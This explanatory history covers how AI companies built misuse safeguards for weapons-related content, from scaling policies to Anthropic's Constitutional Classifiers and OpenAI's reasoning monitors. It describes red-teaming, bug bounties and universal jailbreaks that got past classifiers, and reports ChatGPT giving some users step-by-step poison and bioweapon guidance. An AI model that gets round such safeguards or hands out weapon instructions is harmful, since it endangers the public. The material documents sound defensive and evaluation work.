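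The rule is clear about the required result but gives very little detail on how to achieve it. OpenAI's examples of safeguards were refusals, removing dangerous material from training data, limiting access to trusted users, alerting distribution partners and dividing up sensitive information inside the company. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI mentioned monitoring for misuse but did not require a classifier. The rule therefore depended on the second rating. OpenAI promised to test the protected model under the worst case it knew of, which ought to include known jailbreaks, but it did not specify who would attack the model or for how long. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the document exceeded expectations but was very vague in several places.

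Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The full text, *Frontier Safety Framework*, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. One covers a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, and another covers help for an expert developing new ones. Two more concern cyberattacks. Google DeepMind left thresholds for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to a possible later version, though it was already testing its models for these risks.

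Google DeepMind described four levels of protection against misuse. Level 0, the status quo, already included filters against general misuse. Level 1 added filtering aimed at the specific danger, with periodic red-teaming. At Level 2, the company would set a robustness target in advance and release the model only after red-teaming showed that the safeguards met it. Level 3 meant high confidence that nobody could reach the dangerous ability, and the company called the technical means for this an open research problem.

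Level 2 comes closer than anything in OpenAI's framework to what Anthropic eventually did. But Google DeepMind called the levels "illustrative" and left matching them to thresholds for later, so if a model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, outsiders would not know which level it needed. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for often using "aim" and never "commit". Google DeepMind defended the framework as exploratory and hoped to have it running by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to appear.

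| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for weapons | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Helps people with basic training create a CBRN threat, or experts develop a new one | Significantly helps non-experts with known biological threats, or experts with new ones |
| Safeguards before release | Expert red-teaming, automated detection, fast repair of jailbreaks | Any that reduce the rated risk to medium | Four illustrative levels, not yet matched to thresholds |
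| If they are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release | Put release on hold, or add other protocols |

Anthropic was the most specific of the three companies about safeguards, and the only one to tie classifiers to a threshold. But none of them set a numerical target for success, and nobody had yet built a system from which to estimate a realistic one. A target could have been the number of hours a system should withstand attack, or the maximum share of dangerous questions it could answer.

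### From a promise to a research programme

Three days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explained how the company planned to meet ASL-3. Anthropic was "scaling up research on classifier models for automated detection and response". It wanted classifiers to judge the user's prompt, the model's answer and the conversation as a whole. It also planned to add a process for fixing jailbreaks and to red-team the complete system before release.

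The plan came eight months after the promise, and Anthropic still described much of the work as unsolved. A practical system would have to balance robustness against cost and the experience of ordinary users. The company also found it hard to define safeguards, or choose methods for assessing them, in advance. It preferred to outline the safeguards broadly and then set a clear standard of proof that the finished system had to meet.

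Anthropic rewrote the policy along those lines in October. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the CBRN threshold more precise by comparing what people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The comparison assumes attackers who have funding and up to a year to work but start with no specialist knowledge. The fixed 2023 baseline prevents a new model from seeming harmless merely because other AI models have become just as dangerous.

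Anthropic replaced the old safeguards list with seven criteria. The company had to map the ways an attacker might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, red-team them, fix jailbreaks quickly and monitor whether the defences were working. It also needed rules for trusted users with fewer restrictions, and a plan for models running on other companies' platforms. The red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.

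The new criteria dropped the expected number of red-teaming hours, the suggested deadline for repairing a jailbreak and the 30-day minimum for keeping logs. They also did not mention classifiers. Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and argued that the right pass mark for red-teaming depended on factors such as how fast it could respond to a jailbreak. That is a reasonable position for a company that had not finished building the system, and a token classifier would not satisfy a rule about results. But outsiders could have checked a number of hours or a deadline more easily than a judgement by Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

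The revision also made a delay less likely. If the full safeguards were not ready, those two officials could approve a simpler substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a subject or sending questions about it to a weaker model. Anthropic would withdraw the model only if no substitute was adequate. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without similar protections, because its own contribution to the danger would be small.

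Anthropic also included the classifiers in a separate description of its plans, which it published the same day and called non-binding. It planned to combine real-time checks on prompts and answers with a slower review afterwards. For example, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, could pass anything suspicious to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same update, Anthropic admitted that some of its recent tests for dangerous abilities had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so they could have missed a model reaching a threshold. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model's abilities was low.

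In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2, so none required the new safeguards yet. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (Anthropic, March 2025) reported that models were approaching or exceeding expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but still fell short of the point at which the company would consider the risk to national security substantially higher.

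## 2024 to May 2025: Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to Claude Opus 4

In August 2024, two months before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic asked outsiders to attack misuse classifiers that it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. However, Anthropic already had an invitation-only programme for problems in its released models.

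These classifiers were the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 nine months later. Sharma and colleagues, who built the system, described the work as part of the company's commitments under the RSP. Before they published the method in January 2025, several of them worked on two smaller studies that help explain its design.

### Quick repairs and a narrow target

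Defences had a long record of failure, and attackers had publicly beaten even the best new ones for language models within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether a company could instead notice a new jailbreak soon after someone used it and quickly block everything similar.

The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and gave each of five defences a few successful examples of each strategy. In a step they called jailbreak proliferation, a language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defences learned from those. Retraining a classifier that reads the user's prompt worked best. After one example of each strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions that the classifier had never seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often.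 Without the variations, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full number. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary questions than before.

But Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, and they warned that attackers who knew how the repairs worked might find ways to evade them. The approach also assumes that the company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. A repair the next day would be too late if a single answer could cause a disaster, so rapid repair suits the long weapons projects that Anthropic worried about most.

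The other study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), tested whether defence gets easier when the developer wants to forbid only one thing, in this case help with making a bomb. An answer counted as harmful only if it went well beyond Wikipedia and gave enough detail for a schoolchild to build a lethal device. Even with this narrow definition, every defence tested failed against at least one kind of attack.

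The defences included seven chatbots with ordinary refusal training. The researchers wrote one question by hand and adjusted it for each chatbot, and each gave dangerous help in at least 20% of attempts. They also trained three versions of one chatbot to refuse known jailbreaks. These versions refused the jailbreaks they were trained on, but still answered the handwritten question in 10% to 60% of attempts.

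To evaluate classifiers, Wang and colleagues made each one strict enough to catch every successful jailbreak of a given kind, then measured what percentage of ordinary requests it would refuse. Refusing more than 5% counted as a failure. For three kinds of attack, one existing classifier, built on a much more powerful model than the others, would have refused at most 0.24% of ordinary requests, but to stop a fourth kind it would have had to refuse every ordinary request.

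The team then built an exchange classifier that works through a checklist before classifying an exchange. In a public challenge, people got past it six times in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used what they learned to improve it. The final version withstood four of the five kinds of attack. But it consistently missed one of 321 jailbreaks that other researchers had collected, and attempts to improve it further either made it perform worse or did not make it more robust overall.

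Forbidding less gives a classifier fewer topics to cover, but an attacker can still phrase a request in any way. A classifier built on a language model can also be misled by the text it reads, and the more capable classifier was especially vulnerable to this. The test was harsher than real life in some respects, because the attackers knew the classifiers' instructions and needed only one success to break a defence. Wang's team had relied on written instructions. Sharma and colleagues kept the narrow target but relied on extensive training instead, and they counted only universal jailbreaks as failures.

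### Writing the rules and generating examples

Anthropic's method begins with the constitution. Sharma and colleagues published the version for chemical weapons. Its forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, preparing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as getting around the controls on buying them. Its allowed list is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and perfume. It also includes crimes such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to stop only chemical weapons.

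Adding examples generated from the allowed list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. A classifier that cannot distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry produces many false positives, so its developer has to make it more lenient, which lets more jailbreaks through.

A version of Claude without refusal training then writes prompts in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Next, software augments the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. These changes preserve the meaning, so the classifier learns to recognise forbidden content in many forms. Finally, the team adds a fixed collection of harmless prompts and answers, some of them written by contractors, to reduce false positives.

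For the prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They left this step out of the later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too similar to the harmful ones and confused the classifier.

Anthropic could generate as many synthetic examples as it wanted about a subject that almost never came up in real traffic, so it avoided the shortage of examples that OpenAI had faced in 2022 with rare kinds of harmful content. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved the results. The team had also tried training the main model to resist successful attacks, but what the model learned did not carry over reliably between settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

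### Training the classifiers and setting the threshold

The input classifier is a language model that reads the prompt inside a template asking whether it is harmful. It is trained to complete the template with the correct verdict. It is also trained to block prompts meant to disguise the answer so that it can't be understood without the prompt, because the output classifier sees only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier.

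The output classifier has an added component that gives a score *s*ₖ between 0 and 1 after every token *k*. During training, the researchers turn these scores into an estimate *p*ₖ that the complete answer will be harmful:

*p*ₖ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₖ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the estimate begins as the latest score and becomes the highest score so far. If the scores after three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the blocking threshold is 0.5, the system stops at the second token. The highest score reflects this because it stays at 0.7. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the token that produced that score.

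The penalty at each token is −log *p*ₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The researchers sum these penalties over the whole answer and add a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. They found that the template method used for prompts was also more accurate for answers, but chose the scoring component because it made streaming simpler.

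To set the blocking thresholds, the team tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The strictest limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on real multi-turn conversations. The other two allowed up to 5% on single questions from real users and up to 5 percentage points more on questions that merely look harmful. Usability was therefore a fixed requirement, whereas Anthropic had prioritized robustness when it built the prototype.

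### The prototype against 183 attackers

For the bounty programme, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted about 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, these active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

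The participants knew the system's general design and had to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. The researchers listed the details that an unguarded model usually gave for each question, and an automated grader checked how many of them appeared in an attacker's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more.

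None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no single report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends somewhat on the threshold, since a report that answered seven or more questions out of ten at the lower level of detail comes fairly close. The researchers argued that the best attackers had mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grader and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than thirty on the easiest, so a real attacker with easier questions might do better.

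A larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. A system that refused everything would also have passed the test. The result still improved on Redwood's filter, which contractors had beaten in under an hour on average, but it did not show that a company could offer a usable chatbot with this level of protection.

The researchers also used prompts from the bounty to compare the layers of defence. In a random sample, about 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training, so refusal training barely helped against these attackers. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even the unguarded model gave few useful answers, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers.

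Sharma and colleagues also calculated how much partial success might help an attacker. Suppose a project consists of several steps, and all of them must succeed. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model's full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best participant, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half, so each step succeeds with probability

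0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a project of 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). For a project of ten steps, it falls only from 60% to 7%. The benefit depends heavily on the number of steps. It also depends on the assumption that one failed step ruins the project, whereas a real attacker could often ask again. The researchers acknowledged this and called the model illustrative.

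### A version that refused far less

For the improved version, the team narrowed the subject to chemical weapons and expanded the list of allowed content. They built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost less to run than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used earlier. They tested the system with about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions. The set included techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and the researchers had removed prompts that did not work even on an unguarded model.

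The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%, and no single technique succeeded on all ten questions. An answer counted as harmful only if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including at least two harmful ones. The output classifier usually reacted in time. In a separate check, Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer where the system would have stopped it and found that harmful information had already got through in 1.17% of attempts.

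The classifiers burdened ordinary users much less than the prototype did. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Almost all of the estimated 23.7% increase in computation came from processing prompts. The classifiers had to process both prompts and answers, and in the sample used for the estimate, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600.

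The extra refusals fell mostly on people with a reason to ask about chemistry. In a sample of real users' chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a standard academic test but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry. The overall rate was also low partly because the classifiers covered a narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

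The remaining weakness of this evidence was that software had generated the attacks in advance. A fixed set of attacks can show that a classifier recognises a wide range of known techniques, but the attacks don't change in response to failed attempts. For its next test, Anthropic again had people carry out the attacks.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each by getting a detailed answer to a question. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

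Anthropic reported that 13,960 people took part and that 339 of them passed at least the first level. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two used methods too specific to count as universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

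Each of the four winners needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. A jailbreak that worked on several questions did not make the rest easy. After reaching the last level, each winner needed at least three more hours to pass it. On average, the successful answers contained about 70% as many of the listed details as an unguarded model's answers, although participants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed.

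Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have watched for users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a criminal group could also have more time, and more money at stake, than people competing for $20,000.

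The outcome is hard to reconcile with the first version of the RSP, since one participant found a universal jailbreak with roughly the effort that Anthropic had proposed in 2023 for its red-teaming test. The revised policy relied much more on Anthropic's ability to find and fix jailbreaks afterwards.

### Preparing for a threshold nobody had confirmed

Anthropic released its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2 because the model was far enough below the CBRN threshold. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected a later one to approach or cross the threshold. After the launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next frontier model whether or not tests showed it needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to need practice running them.

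In May 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The programme ran until 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, which it released with ASL-3 protections. A similar bounty for models under ASL-3 was still running in March 2026 (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026).

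Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some CBRN tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating the model and said it might return to ASL-2 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, another new model, improved less and did not come close to the level of concern.

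Anthropic called the activation a precaution, which accurately describes its decision to prepare early. By the time of release, though, Anthropic had little choice, because this uncertainty alone required ASL-3 under the RSP. The rule let the company act without waiting for proof of danger, which might have taken months to obtain.

### What the first deployed classifiers covered

In the announcement, Anthropic described the classifiers as blocking a narrow class of harmful CBRN information. It specified in a footnote to its fuller report that they initially covered only biological weapons, and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 therefore did not at first target chemical weapons, which had been the subject of the public demonstration. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic still relied on the model's older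 safeguards, such as refusal training.

For the released version, Anthropic divided requests into three groups: prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but were close to the dangerous subjects. The last group matters most for working biologists. An organisation with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from some of the blocking. Anthropic checked that applicants were genuine organisations with basic security and a record of following its usage policy. It continued to monitor exempt users and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

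Customers can also use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, and a jailbreaker would look for the least protected one. Anthropic therefore applied consistent real-time classifiers and the same exemption rules on its own service and its partners' platforms. It also ran offline monitoring and rapid repair on all of them, with some technical differences.

Since none of this would restrain someone who stole the model's weights, ASL-3 also required stronger security. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. The company aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but did not claim it could stop sophisticated insiders or a government that specifically targeted it.

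### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic tested several versions of its classifiers, and the most thorough human tests were not of the version it released.

| Version | Subject | Main test | Result | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons | About 10,000 synthetic prompts | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more refusals |
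| Public demonstration | Chemical weapons | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not published |
| Release candidate | Biological weapons | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 0.3% got through | Not published |

Anthropic acknowledged that its release classifiers might be easier to beat than those in the demonstration because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. In automated tests, however, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had extracted substantial detail during tests of an early version, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the first bounty. This is encouraging, but the attackers had designed those prompts against older classifiers. The bounty in May was a better test because participants could adapt to the updated classifiers. Anthropic reported only that this and other red-teaming had found a small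 number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had a remedy for each.

Anthropic also checked how much dangerous biology the classifiers recognised. For every question from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, they blocked either the question or the model's answer. On two outside tests of related knowledge, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on those tests, because they were designed to leave out the most dangerous material. The figures also give an idea of how often the classifiers might interfere with legitimate virology work.

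To test repairs, Anthropic repeated Peng's experiment on about 16,000 real prompts from the first bounty. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test was more realistic than Peng's because people had written the attacks over weeks, but none of them had tried to beat the repaired classifier.

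Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical training, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

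The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though technical problems had led Anthropic to give it an extra day. This supports the idea that getting past a classifier can damage a model's answers enough to make them of little use. But a trial with eight people per group could easily miss a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would give the same result.

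Anthropic then had to decide whether these safeguards met its own standard of being "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. It argued that nobody could yet quantify the risk reliably, and read the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to a weapon. It admitted that stricter readings were possible, including one that required protection against unlikely paths too, but rejected them as out of proportion to the benefits. Anthropic published a version of the evidence with sensitive parts removed.

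Anthropic's one numerical forecast was that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Over a two-month project, an attacker could therefore get around the classifiers on at most about 6 to 12 days, and a patient one could save up questions for those days. Anthropic expected most such jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, and promised to consider more burdensome measures if they appeared more often than forecast.

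## 2025: how OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta adopted misuse classifiers

In April 2025, about five weeks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a classifier that could block answers about biological and chemical weapons. Both models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the release, called the classifier a reasoning monitor. It was similar to one that OpenAI already used for image generation.

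OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe during about a thousand hours of testing. It calculated that the monitor would have blocked all but four of them, a recall of 98.7%.

The attacks were fixed in advance, and OpenAI acknowledged that its simulation left out attackers who try something new after being blocked. It relied on human monitoring to handle them. OpenAI published no false-positive rate for the monitor, so outsiders could not tell how many legitimate biology questions it would block.

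OpenAI's release of o3 and o4-mini was its first under a revised Preparedness Framework, under which a model still counted as "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisers found that both models were below High in every category, so the framework did not require a formal report on their safeguards. But the company thought its models were "on the cusp" of the biological threshold and expected its models to cross it soon. The models could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

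OpenAI's monitor was therefore arguably the first classifier to block weapons-related content on a frontier model. The case that it was also the first to withstand determined attackers is much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute had tested an early version of the safeguards, but OpenAI did not publish the results with o3.

### OpenAI prepares for the threshold

By 18 June, OpenAI had monitors on every product that offered its frontier models, and it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach it. OpenAI had used the months when its models were below the threshold to improve the software and fix problems in its human reviews.

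OpenAI had trouble finding people who could test the safeguards properly. Most expert red-teamers don't know enough biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience attacking AI models. It recruited both and paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

It also described how its models should handle dual-use questions, whose answers can help with either medicine or weapons. By default, the models would give the public a general explanation without the detail a novice would need to act on it.

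### ChatGPT Agent and the first "High" rating

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, wrote that it was the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It based the rating on a series of small improvements, because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and a company that looked at each improvement in isolation might cross it without noticing.

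The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On a set of virology questions about failed experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could lead someone with moderate experience to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

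OpenAI checked all of the agent's traffic in two stages. In the first, a fast classifier decides whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether it belongs to one of three categories:

- **Weaponisation:** help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual use:** help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent.
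- **Low-risk dual use:** general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The system applies these checks to the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI also trained the main model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to avoid detailed, practical help on dual-use subjects. Customers in a planned trusted-access programme would get detailed dual-use answers, but the system would still block help with weaponisation.

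| Layer | Test material | Result | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's training | Prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% of answers safe | – |
| Main model's training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of answers safe | – |
| Biology classifier | Content resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content | 64.7% |

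The system blocks dangerous content only if both classifiers flag it. Multiplying their detection rates (0.960 × 0.838) suggests that the system would catch about 80% of it, but this is a rough estimate because the rates come from different tests. The reasoning monitor's test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so it was harder than both ordinary use and the test of o3's monitor.

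The main model's training also gives some protection. If the main model failed on 12.1% of attacks and the classifiers independently missed 20%, about 2.4% would get through. But a prompt disguised well enough to get past the main model may well get past the monitor too. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, judged the training and the monitor moderately robust, but warned that sophisticated users might succeed more often than OpenAI's figures suggest. It also criticized OpenAI for not explaining which test results it would find concerning.

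About one in three of the reasoning monitor's flags was wrong, even in a test with many dangerous examples. In ordinary traffic, where such examples are very rare, the share of wrong flags would probably be much higher. The biology classifier's mistakes matter less, since it only passes content on for a closer look. OpenAI chose to favour catching dangerous content over avoiding false positives, and it warned that the system would sometimes block safe uses. It did not publish a false-positive rate for real traffic.

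### What the attackers found

Sixteen people with biosafety-related PhDs attacked an early version of the agent's safeguards. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, including 110 they believed were unsafe and 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. Sixteen of these submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before the release, OpenAI either fixed the weakness behind each one or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

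FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the system and found three weaknesses, each of which let an attacker get past some of the defences. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system. It still thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

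The UK AI Security Institute was more successful, finding seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent over four rounds of attacks and repairs that began with o3. OpenAI gave the institute's testers an advantage over ordinary attackers by letting them read the monitor's reasoning and rules. OpenAI fixed all seven vulnerabilities and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. The results don't show how long the repaired version would have withstood further attacks.

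OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent would help novices. People without a background in biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing biological weapons, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one subject, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without.

The trial was designed to detect only a large effect and found none, so a smaller benefit remains possible, particularly on the first subject. OpenAI also cited the trial as evidence that people could not gradually collect dangerous information through a series of harmless-looking questions. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI's threat model is based on an attacker using the model for weeks or months.

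OpenAI acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, even if the system then blocked the final answer. The company thought these summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of red-teaming traffic. The system referred every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a fairly easy test, since people hired to attack a system break its rules far more often than a cautious criminal would. NTI called OpenAI's overall approach commendable but thought the real test would come in use.

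### GPT-5 and the Wall Street Journal's report

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after the agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI treated the slower model, gpt-5-thinking, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although, as with the agent, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

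In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into what OpenAI had known before these releases and what happened after them. The newspaper relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies. According to a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, OpenAI's staff found in 2022 that ChatGPT had limited knowledge of biology and chemistry, and managers were not very worried. But OpenAI hired scientists to test the chatbot, who found that it sometimes broke its own rules in longer conversations.

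Internal tests reportedly showed by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to Digital Trends' account of the investigation. The following year, employees predicted that the model might become able to meaningfully help someone with little biology training. This fits OpenAI's July 2025 statement that its biological and chemical safeguards built on more than a year of work. If the report is right, the company knew about the weakness in longer conversations well before it announced a blocking monitor for biology and chemistry.

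The investigation also suggests that the new safeguards missed some dangerous exchanges. From summer 2025, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and some received step-by-step instructions. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. In one reported case, a user received instructions for making a poison and then said he planned to kill his parents.

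OpenAI told the newspaper that it could identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information, and that it reports credible, imminent threats to the police. The bans show that the company did identify these users, but in at least some cases apparently only after they had their answers. It's unclear how many were serious, or which model and safeguards each had encountered.

Most of the questions were about poisons, according to OpenAI. That may explain some of the misses, because the high-risk dual-use category in the agent's rules covered only self-replicating agents, and poisons do not replicate. The problem is harder because ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce 25,000 wrong flags daily. Executives were reportedly reluctant to let the models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health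 workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

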